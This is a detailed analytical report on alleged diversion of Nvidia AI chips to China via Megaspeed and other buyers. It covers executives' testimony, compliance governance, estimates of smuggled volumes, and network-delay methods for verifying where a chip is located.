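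Commerce began its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The two departments confirmed the investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). Having Chinese clients does not by itself prove that Megaspeed broke the rules, which then allowed some remote access. According to Estrada's *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (2026), the central question is whether the physical chips went to China.

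Huang told senators that he first heard of the American investigation in 2024. This weakens his statement in Taipei more than any other fact, because when he said there was no evidence of any diversion, he had known since the previous year that his own government was investigating one of his customers for it. The investigation was a reason to be less definite, even though it wasn't evidence of guilt and he may have thought it would come to nothing.

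Some time after Huang heard about it, Nvidia's inspectors had difficulty inspecting Megaspeed's data centres. Huang said the company got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes for whatever reason", and decided to stop selling to it as a result. Yet he had told the House that site visits found nothing to substantiate the claims of smuggling. Both statements can be true, but together they make the visits poor evidence that Megaspeed was honest, because a customer that decides which machines inspectors see can hide evidence of smuggling. Company-1 allegedly used dummies to satisfy Super Micro's auditors, and keeping the auditors away from part of the room would have been even simpler.

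The reluctance may have been innocent. Cloud companies promise their tenants confidentiality, and a tenant that had rented a whole row of servers might well object to visitors from the manufacturer. Megaspeed could have addressed that by letting Nvidia read the serial numbers without touching the machines, or by asking the tenant for permission. It is unclear whether Nvidia proposed anything like this.

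Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), also a summary by the majority. The committee does not say whose chips they were. Fifty accelerators would fill about six servers. Teter's attitude was reasonable if the customer had 20,000 accelerators, since it could easily lose track of 50 through repairs and clerical errors. But if inspectors looked for 500 and couldn't find 50, his attitude was complacent, because a tenth of the sample would be missing, and the same proportion of a large customer's stock would be worth a great deal of money.

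In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline that Gioino cites. Huang's denial came the same month, but the timeline as Gioino reports it does not show which came first, and such a request might go to a company's lawyers without the chief executive hearing of it. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June.

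### The two dates for the block

Teter told the committee that he directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, four months after the date that the company and Huang give. He may have been confirming or widening an earlier decision by the compliance staff, perhaps to add Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that Nvidia also blocked. The majority's summary may have condensed his answer. Or the June listing may not have stopped all sales, so that he had to step in. Nvidia's shipping records from June to October 2025 would settle the question.

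At some point in 2025, Jensen Huang met Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive and no relation, and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singapore government's investigation into her. Two senior Nvidia managers, Raymond Teh and Jay Puri, who ran worldwide sales operations, also attended. Teter learned of the meeting from an email and understood that the Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days, and shortly afterwards to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Kessler referred him to the enforcement staff, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss the investigation.

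The New York Times dated Teter's contact with the investigators to August 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). If so, Nvidia's top lawyer was asking about the inquiry two months after the company had supposedly cut Megaspeed off. The newspaper also reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after he stepped in, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Its sources were unnamed officials, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". The case later went to the Justice Department at that department's request, so any halt at Commerce did not end it.

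A seller with doubts about a customer is supposed to ask questions, and BIS is a sensible place to ask them. Teter was doing his job if he wanted to know whether Nvidia could safely supply Megaspeed, but not if he was finding out for Megaspeed how much trouble it was in. When the committee asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter, who evidently didn't know, said that one "must consider the possibility".

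Huang testified that he had a business and intimate relationship with Alice Huang, and that they were in sporadic contact from late 2023, about when Nvidia certified Megaspeed, until a few months before the interview. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang says that he never suspected such links and that the government never warned him about her. Whether or not the accusation is true, the chief executive had a personal interest in a customer whom his staff were supposed to examine. Teter believes that Huang withheld information from him. If the compliance team had known about the relationship, it could have kept Huang out of decisions about Megaspeed and treated the account with more suspicion.

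Huang told the House that he learned of the no-sell listing only afterwards, which helps Nvidia. If that is right, people below him cut off a large customer without asking his permission, something Super Micro's staff allegedly could not do with Company-1. On 1 December he said he didn't know the reason for the listing, but on 3 December he gave senators one. His staff may have briefed him in between.

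### What counts as knowledge

For sales before Nvidia heard of any investigation, the main legal question is who owned Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, the headquarters test made Megaspeed a restricted buyer from November 2023, the month Nvidia certified it. Nvidia would have a good defense if Megaspeed showed it false ownership papers. If Nvidia never asked for ownership papers, it was careless, but it did not have knowledge unless other information pointed to a Chinese parent.

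News of the investigation changed Nvidia's situation in 2024. A federal inquiry into whether a customer is diverting chips is about as clear a red flag as a seller can get short of an order to stop. Many inquiries come to nothing, so this one didn't establish a high probability of a violation, but it called for questions, and for a halt to sales if the answers were unsatisfactory. Nvidia did visit the sites, so it would be unfair to say it did nothing.

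Much depends on when Megaspeed's reluctance became apparent, which Huang did not date precisely. If the inspectors ran into it in May 2025, Nvidia stopped selling within weeks, roughly as the guidance recommends. If they ran into it in autumn 2024 and sales went on until the following June, Nvidia shipped for more than half a year to a company that it knew was under investigation for diversion and that seemed to be hiding equipment. BIS could then plausibly say that Nvidia had consciously disregarded what it knew. With billions of dollars of chips involved, that could be very expensive for Nvidia.

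BIS would still have to show that a violation occurred. Neither Huang's admission nor Clayton's remarks establishes that Megaspeed diverted anything. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai linked to Alice Huang, according to Stanciuc. No American licence policy allows Blackwell chips in mainland China, so if the report is right, somebody broke the rules. But Alice Huang is a former executive, so her link to the data centre does not establish a link to Megaspeed, and the chips could have come from another supplier. Serial numbers would help, because Nvidia could check which server maker received the boards and ask it who bought them.

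The sales after June 2025 look worse for Nvidia on the evidence so far. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving accelerators from other Nvidia customers, and Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the sales block. A block they don't know about is nearly useless against a company that buys from them. It stops Nvidia from selling to Megaspeed directly, but Super Micro or any other seller could still supply Megaspeed in good faith. Nvidia could have prevented this by emailing its server makers and holding back boards for any order that named Megaspeed or one of its affiliates.

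Nvidia may have had reasons for keeping quiet. Telling a dozen companies that a customer is suspected of smuggling risks a lawsuit from the customer if the suspicion is wrong, and it might alert people whom investigators are watching. But Nvidia could have given the instruction without the reason, and it could have asked the investigators, with whom it was in touch that summer, whether they objected.

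Whether the silence was unlawful depends on what Nvidia knew. If Nvidia supplied a server maker's general stock and never heard that Megaspeed was the buyer, it did not have the knowledge that General Prohibition Ten requires. If its salespeople knew which large orders were for Megaspeed, as they often do when chips are scarce, Nvidia's decision to stop supplying Megaspeed would be evidence against it, because it could hardly claim to have seen nothing wrong with the buyer.

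Nvidia's voluntary block on Megaspeed is a sign of caution, not an admission of guilt, and if BIS routinely treated such blocks as proof of knowledge, companies would learn not to keep block lists. A fairer, narrower inference is that by June 2025 Nvidia had enough doubt about Megaspeed to forgo its business, and therefore enough to ask who else was supplying it. One obvious name would have been Aivres, Megaspeed's primary supplier and an affiliate of an Entity List company.

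Huang told senators that Nvidia is learning about Megaspeed's affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". Nvidia had evidently identified Speedmatrix, since it blocked the company, and Teter said Nvidia has been blocking companies associated with Alice Huang's network since November. That was a late start, given that BIS had recommended in May 2025 that sellers of advanced chips find out who owns their new customers. Blocking companies by name is also not enough, because a buyer can use a different name.

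The two House chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness" about his role in national security. The phrase has a stricter meaning in law. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to recall the affairs of one's largest customers doesn't meet that test, though deciding not to open the boxes because chips might be missing would come much closer.

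Huang's poor memory wouldn't protect Nvidia, because what its staff knew can also count against the company. The people to question are those who visited Megaspeed and those who wrote the no-sell entry. President Trump announced on 23 November that the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but this leaves open whether Nvidia or Megaspeed broke the law. Huang also testified that he routinely deletes his messages, which is common but will make it harder to establish what he knew in May 2025.

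Nvidia's strongest defence is its claim that Commerce never warned it about Megaspeed, and members of both parties are seeking an explanation. Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since the start of 2025. A letter about Megaspeed would contradict Nvidia's account and nearly settle the question of what it knew when it made later sales. If Commerce sent no such letter, officials share the blame for whatever Megaspeed received, but Nvidia would still have to answer for what it had learned from its own visits and from the request for its records.

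It would be hard to prove from public evidence that Nvidia knowingly supplied a smuggler before June 2025, though that evidence readily shows that the company had reasons for concern from 2024 onwards. The charge that best fits the facts is that Nvidia recognised a problem and then did too little to keep its chips from reaching Megaspeed by another route.

### The new compliance posts

Nobody at Nvidia seems to have been clearly in charge of preventing diversion. Huang repeatedly told the House that Teter was responsible for export compliance, customer due diligence and dealings with the government. According to Meeks, Teter said the next day that "it really wasn't him". Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes chips for video games.

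Nvidia's proxy statement of May 2026 acknowledged that the company had no chief compliance officer, but senior managers were responsible for risks in their own areas, and the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee oversaw trade compliance. This arrangement can work for routine risks. It works less well for a decision such as whether to drop a large customer, because the sales chief, the general counsel and the chief executive are all involved, and each can assume that another has checked.

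Teter's view of diversion may have been part of the problem. House Republicans say that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia to use two Chinese firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as facilitators for licensed H200 sales. When asked about reports that the firms might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters because a licence to supply ByteDance does not permit sales to a military laboratory, and the conditions on H200 sales exist largely to stop chips licensed for one from reaching the other. His remark makes more sense if he thought of diversion only as chips crossing a border.

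Nvidia's board announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on 17 November 2026. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, with Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as members. It will meet at least quarterly and work with independent experts. Neal also chairs the governance committee, which was already responsible for trade compliance, so there is some continuity in oversight. The compliance teams were to report to the new committee and to Colette Kress, the finance chief, who was running the company at the time.

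Huang was back as chief executive by the end of the month. On 30 November, Nvidia said its new chief compliance officer would report to him and the board, rather than through a committee as earlier planned, according to Reuters' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). The chief security officer and a new vice-president of global intelligence and national security will also report to Huang. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why.

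One argument for the arrangement is that a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive is more likely to get staff and money, and to hear about big deals before the company signs them. Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that reporting to both the chief executive and the board is perfectly normal. He thinks what matters is "which reporting line carries the authority to hire, fire and determine compensation".

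On 8 November, Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation into whether Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive broke American law or company policy. The new compliance officer, who answers to Huang, will presumably have to examine the Megaspeed account and collect evidence about decisions in which he was involved. At Super Micro, the compliance chief was also the finance chief, and a founder allegedly pressed staff to release shipments. Nvidia could guard against similar problems by letting its compliance officer stop any shipment, and by allowing only the board committee to overrule that decision or dismiss the officer.

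On 4 December, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it would file its quarterly report late because of "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, and that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the board's investigation now also covers possible breaches of export control rules and Puri's relationship with a former Super Micro sales leader. Puri attended the 2025 meeting about Megaspeed and has since left his post.

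Nvidia's explanation of the weakness in its financial controls covers failures that would also have hampered export compliance, though the weakness is not a finding that Nvidia broke export law. According to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), senior managers did not report relationships that the conflict-of-interest policy required them to disclose, and staff did not pass hotline reports up to the people who should have seen them. An inspector worried about unopened boxes at a customer close to the chief executive might well have used that hotline. Nvidia also disclosed that it is re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan for compliance with American rules.

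## Estimates of how many chips have been diverted

Nvidia has dismissed chip smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Both descriptions could be fair, because Nvidia sells far more chips worldwide than China has.

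Nobody has counted the diverted chips, so researchers extrapolate from court cases, news reports, online listings and trade statistics. The total matters less to the chipmaker's responsibility than the number of buyers it is spread across. Nvidia could visit every customer if 500,000 accelerators were split evenly among ten of them, but not if they were split among 10,000.

Some estimates are given in chips and others in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed. In Epoch AI's figures, an A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half H100s.

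### Counting sellers in China

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year, and it expected larger efforts later (CNAS, 2023). In June 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

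Their model has two smuggling routes. In the first, many small shell companies buy from resellers abroad and supply vendors in China. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 such vendors in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives:

75 vendors × 130 chips × 12 months ≈ 117,000 chips a year

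The result is so uncertain mainly because sales per vendor could vary by a factor of about 60.

In the second route, one to ten cloud companies in Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators a year and send at least 40% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist estimated a 20% chance that this route operated alongside the first in 2024. That estimate looks low now that American prosecutors have described something similar at Company-1, Super Micro's Southeast Asian customer.

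Estimates based on the number of vendors can count the same chips twice, since two dealers may advertise the same server or sell it to each other. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, while listings can miss chips held by companies that arrange their own imports, since those companies don't need to advertise.

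### Counting known cases

The Justice Department has announced dollar figures for four of the American cases: $3.89 million in Tampa, $160 million in Houston, $510 million in the Super Micro case, and more than $300 million in Greg Lui's case (also reported in Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*).

$3.89m + $160m + $510m + $300m ≈ $974m

The Tampa figure is money received from China rather than the value of the chips, but it hardly affects the total. Replacing the Houston figure with the $50 million worth of chips that reached China lowers the total to about $864 million. The Super Micro figure covers only a few weeks. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the total would be about $2.85 billion.

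Epoch AI puts Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $510 million bought about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Lui's $300 million would have bought around 8,500 accelerators at the price of his one published order, assuming they were H100s in servers of eight. Adding the Houston and Tampa cases and Epoch AI's figure of 1,600 for ALX Solutions gives a total of about 41,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 if all of Company-1's servers are counted.

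Epoch AI's own list also includes the Singapore cases, journalists' reports and Megaspeed, and comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then adjusts for doubtful allegations and undetected smuggling. It treats between half and all of Company-1's purchases as diverted, and between none and all of the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed. The midpoints reduce the list to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of the reported volume is accurate and that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling:

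190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper limit as 60%. A rough version of the calculation gives 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%. The central estimate of 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

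Epoch AI's list does not include Lui's case. His alleged exports date from 2023 and 2024, but prosecutors announced the case about five months after Epoch AI published its estimate.

Applying the same detection rate to large and small schemes is less convincing. Dividing by 0.25 assumes that for every Company-1 the authorities have found, they have missed the equivalent of three more. A scheme of that size needs many servers, warehouses and accomplices, so it should be easier to detect. If investigators find 80% of the volume moved by schemes as large as Company-1 and Megaspeed but only 25% of the rest, the total falls to about 260,000.

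Epoch AI makes a second estimate from the Chinese resale market, using a vendor model much like Grunewald and Fist's, and gets a median of 700,000 chips. It combines its two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which gives 660,000 with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because errors in one estimate partly cancel errors in the other. They cancel less if both models rely on the same news reports, and five cases appear in the evidence for both. An estimate of 452,000 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter, also started from Grunewald and Fist's work. The broad agreement among the three is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

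### Sales contracts and customs records

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, but Reuters could not verify the finding (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, but did not address the amount.

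Epoch AI converts the newspaper's $1 billion figure to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by four for an annual figure would be risky, because the H20 ban had just created unusual demand. Adding the $1 billion to the figures from the American cases would be worse, because the two may largely cover the same machines. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China during the same spring, and Epoch AI thinks smuggled hardware can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, so those servers alone could have sold for $765 million to $1.02 billion.

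Trade statistics can be used to estimate smuggling without relying on detected cases. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling the chips is legal in China. The $3.2 billion gap would be worth about 90,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips. But two countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods travelling through a third port, and some of the servers may contain no accelerators. The method also misses chips that smugglers declared as another product or sent by another route.

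Documents that name the chips record very little of the diversion. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted chips over about six months. Kondi also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years, and says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

The figures below overlap, so they should not be added together.

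| Estimate | Period | Published or summed figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 159,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 480,000 |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion at resale prices | 44,000 |
| American prosecutions | 2022 to 2025 | $0.86 billion to $2.85 billion | 41,000 to 153,000 |
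| Malaysian trade gap | 2024 and 2025 | $3.2 billion | 90,000 to 180,000 |

Chips that reach Hong Kong may be resold outside China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that say they resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong.

### Nvidia's sales and the Culper claim

Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and about $216 billion in the next, so the two years nearly match 2024 and 2025. Servers in the American cases cost roughly $30,000 per accelerator. At that price:

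2024: 140,000 × $30,000 = $4.2 billion, or 3.2% of Nvidia's sales

2025: 280,000 × $30,000 = $8.4 billion, or 3.9% of Nvidia's sales

The Financial Times's figure of $1 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's sales that quarter. At 751,000 chips, the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, the share would be about 10%. The true shares are somewhat lower, because part of a server's price goes to the server maker and its other suppliers.

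In May 2026, Culper Research made the much bigger claim that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Culper is a short seller that had bet on Nvidia's share price falling, so it stood to profit if investors believed the claim. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reproduces Culper's summary, which draws on company filings, trade records and unnamed current and former employees. One former Nvidia employee put the Chinese share of the data centre business at "20% to 40%".

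Nvidia's computing revenue that year was roughly $160 billion, so Culper's figure of a fifth would be about $32 billion. The top of Epoch AI's range is about $22.5 billion, so smuggling alone probably can't explain Culper's figure. Culper also counts sales to companies in Southeast Asia that keep the chips there and rent them to Chinese customers. Its figure may fairly measure Nvidia's dependence on Chinese demand, but it does not measure diversion.

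*Short seller targets Nvidia over alleged China exposure through intermediaries* (2026) notes that Nvidia had already said its data centre checks found no diversion. If true, that would rebut the allegation of smuggling but not the one about renting. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts China at 9% of Nvidia's total sales for the year, or about $19 billion. This figure doesn't directly rebut the allegations either, because it is a share of all sales, including products other than accelerators.

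The estimate for Megaspeed depends heavily on how diversion is defined. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of them, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Counting every chip used by or for Chinese companies could give a figure close to 136,000, while counting only missing hardware gives at most 50,000. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips in additional warehouses, which would bring the count of missing hardware close to zero. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's computing power, whereas Epoch AI leaves out remote use.

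### A few large buyers or many small ones

Company-1 and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, or 89%. All but three of the other cases exceed 1,000 chips, and those three total 466. If Nvidia had examined every buyer that accumulated 1,000 accelerators, it would have covered nearly all of the known volume, provided the buyers did not split their orders among several names.

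Prosecutors and journalists prefer large cases, so the list of known cases doesn't show how common small ones are. The New York Times found nearly 100 online stores claiming to sell the chips, and one vendor described orders of 200 or 300 at a time. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 466,000 chips over two years. In orders of 250, that would be roughly 1,900 orders, or about one a month from each of 75 vendors, so small orders could account for the whole amount.

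Many small sellers in China may still get their chips from a few large diversions abroad. Super Micro servers were popular on the black market, and a single reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled about $400 million of the $1 billion estimated by the Financial Times. For a chipmaker, the number of buyers who divert chips out of the lawful supply chain matters, not the number of shops that sell them in Shenzhen.

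If all the allegations about Company-1 and Megaspeed are true, the two supplied 38% of Epoch AI's median total. If only the $510 million worth of servers reached China and Megaspeed diverted nothing, the share is about 4%. Reports of another large channel could change these estimates. Grunewald reports that two unnamed people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, claim she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch AI's total, though the shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

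The largest buyers were also the easiest to question. Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. If Nvidia knew how many servers OBON was buying, it could have seen that something was odd without sending an inspector.

Large orders sometimes triggered an inspection. Grunewald and Fist describe a 2024 case in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company. Its broker rented data centre space to house the chips temporarily, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. According to Epoch AI, an order this large required an inspection. The chips later went to China.

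Even the low estimate for Company-1 is a lot of computing power to lose through one customer, which supports a duty to vet large buyers closely. The evidence doesn't show that such vetting would stop most diversion, and smugglers could respond by placing smaller orders through distributors, where server makers and resellers would have a better chance of noticing them.

### Records that would narrow the range

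Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips is probably the most useful single number. In the rough sum above, removing Megaspeed's missing chips lowers the estimate by about 180,000 H100-equivalents, because the model scales up every alleged chip to allow for undetected ones. Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses. Two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers, so the list of serial numbers and locations matters as much as the total. The serial numbers also need checking against the hardware, because Allen's written testimony to the House science committee cites a report of smugglers copying them onto other servers.

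Grunewald and Fist treat Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 as a sign of diversion, but Nvidia reported those sales by billing address and said that most of the goods went elsewhere. Shipping records that list deliveries by country and final customer would show how many accelerators Southeast Asia received. Nvidia probably has much of this information for the large orders it helps negotiate.

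Service records could reveal that a buyer no longer has its chips. If 1% of accelerators needed repair each year, a customer with 10,000 would make about 100 claims a year. A customer that made none might have its own technicians, or might no longer have the hardware. Experts told Culper that Nvidia could also see warning signs in sales without warranties and servers "going dark".

Researchers could use serial numbers to estimate the detection rate instead of guessing it. Suppose prosecutors had traced 20,000 diverted accelerators, and researchers separately collected 1,000 serial numbers from hardware on sale in China. If 250 of those 1,000 were on the prosecutors' list, the detection rate would be about 25%, and the total number of diverted accelerators would be about 80,000. The method works only if the two samples are independent. Nvidia and its server makers could help build both lists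 by matching each serial number to its first buyer.

None of these records would show who is using a chip that stayed in Malaysia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping Chinese companies' overseas chip rentals in August 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs customer information from cloud companies to measure this use, even if it doesn't plan to block the rentals.

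## What a chipmaker can check after the sale

Nvidia said in 2025 that it couldn't track its chips. It had not built a way to do so at the time, but it later acknowledged that a system for reporting "limited telemetry", including a chip's location, was technically feasible, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Each modern accelerator carries a secret key that it can use to prove its identity, so Nvidia mainly had to write software. James Petrie, a chip-security researcher who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think writing it would be "that much work".

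Nvidia gets some information about sold chips without seeking it, and it can get more by measuring network delays or visiting the buyer.

### Information from ordinary business

| Record | What it can reveal | Why it may reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Which server maker received a board and, with that company's records, who bought the server | Nobody reads the number after delivery without a reason, and smugglers can copy it onto other hardware |
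| Warranty returns | Who has a chip now, and where it was sent from | Most chips never fail, and the owner of a smuggled one can pay an independent repairer |
| Support requests | Who is running a machine, since fault logs usually identify the chip | Server makers handle many requests themselves |
| Software downloads | An account name and a network address | One person can download a driver through a foreign address and copy it to thousands of machines |
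| Telemetry (automatic readings from a running machine) | Which chips are switched on and how hard they are working | It comes only from machines whose owners have installed the reporting software |

These records are most useful when they contradict each other. If Nvidia sold a board for a server in Johor and a company in Hong Kong sends it back for repair, Nvidia has a red flag without inspecting anything. BIS guidance then requires Nvidia to ask questions before it supplies more goods to the Johor buyer.

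A lack of warranty returns is weaker evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a customer with 1,000 accelerators would expect four or five replacements a year and have about a 1% chance of needing none, but a customer with 100 would need none in most years. The rate is rough because it reflects only about five replacements a year at one centre. Warranty records can therefore help Nvidia spot another case as large as Megaspeed, but they are almost no help in checking a reseller's order for a dozen servers.

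### How network delay gives a location

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate an accelerator because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual alternative, which relies on "landmark" servers whose positions the checker knows and trusts.

A landmark server sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the reply in advance. The server times the round trip, halves it, and multiplies by the speed of a signal in optical fibre, which is about 200,000 km a second, or two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

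(0.010 s ÷ 2) × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km

The chip can be no more than 1,000 km from the server. It may be much closer, because cables bend, routers cause delays and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Every millisecond lost in these ways adds 100 km to the limit.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the strait. No part of mainland China is within 1,000 km of Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the mainland. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

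A smuggler can easily delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a short delay is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A long delay proves little, because a 40-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building in Johor. For the test to be useful, the chipmaker has to treat a slow reply as a failure to prove the chip's location and leave the owner to explain it.

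The chip's reply time to each server puts it within a circle around that server, so using several servers narrows its location to the area where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users close to the border of a restricted country may need unusually high accuracy. Hanoi, for instance, is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply in under 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip was in Vietnam.

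Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use a private fibre line to make a chip seem closer than it is. This works against a checker who assumes the slow, winding routes of the ordinary internet, but not against one who uses the physical limit. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, which would raise the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km, but that would still exclude China in the Singapore example. A smuggler who takes control of a landmark server can falsify its timings, and one with physical access to a chip might extract its key and have another machine answer for it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose to counter key theft by recognising each chip from small physical differences, a method they have tested on a small scale. These attacks take much more skill than sticking one label over another, as the workers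 in the Houston case allegedly did.

### How accurate the trials were

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented accelerators and tried to confirm their locations using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. They timed connections from 169 devices around the world to a machine with a B200. The closest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of it, and all the measurements together placed the machine within 44 km of its expected data centre. The timings also ruled out all 11 false locations they tested. For a V100, an older Nvidia chip, the nearest reliable device was farther away and the location was accurate only to 270 km, but the test again ruled out all 11 false locations.

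Another test measured outwards from a machine said to be in Sofia to 30 reference points. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not exclude Reykjavik, so accuracy depends heavily on having a reference point near the machine. In the B200 trial, one of the 169 devices gave a physically impossible result because its registered position was wrong, which is a reason for a chipmaker to run its own landmark servers rather than rely on other people's devices.

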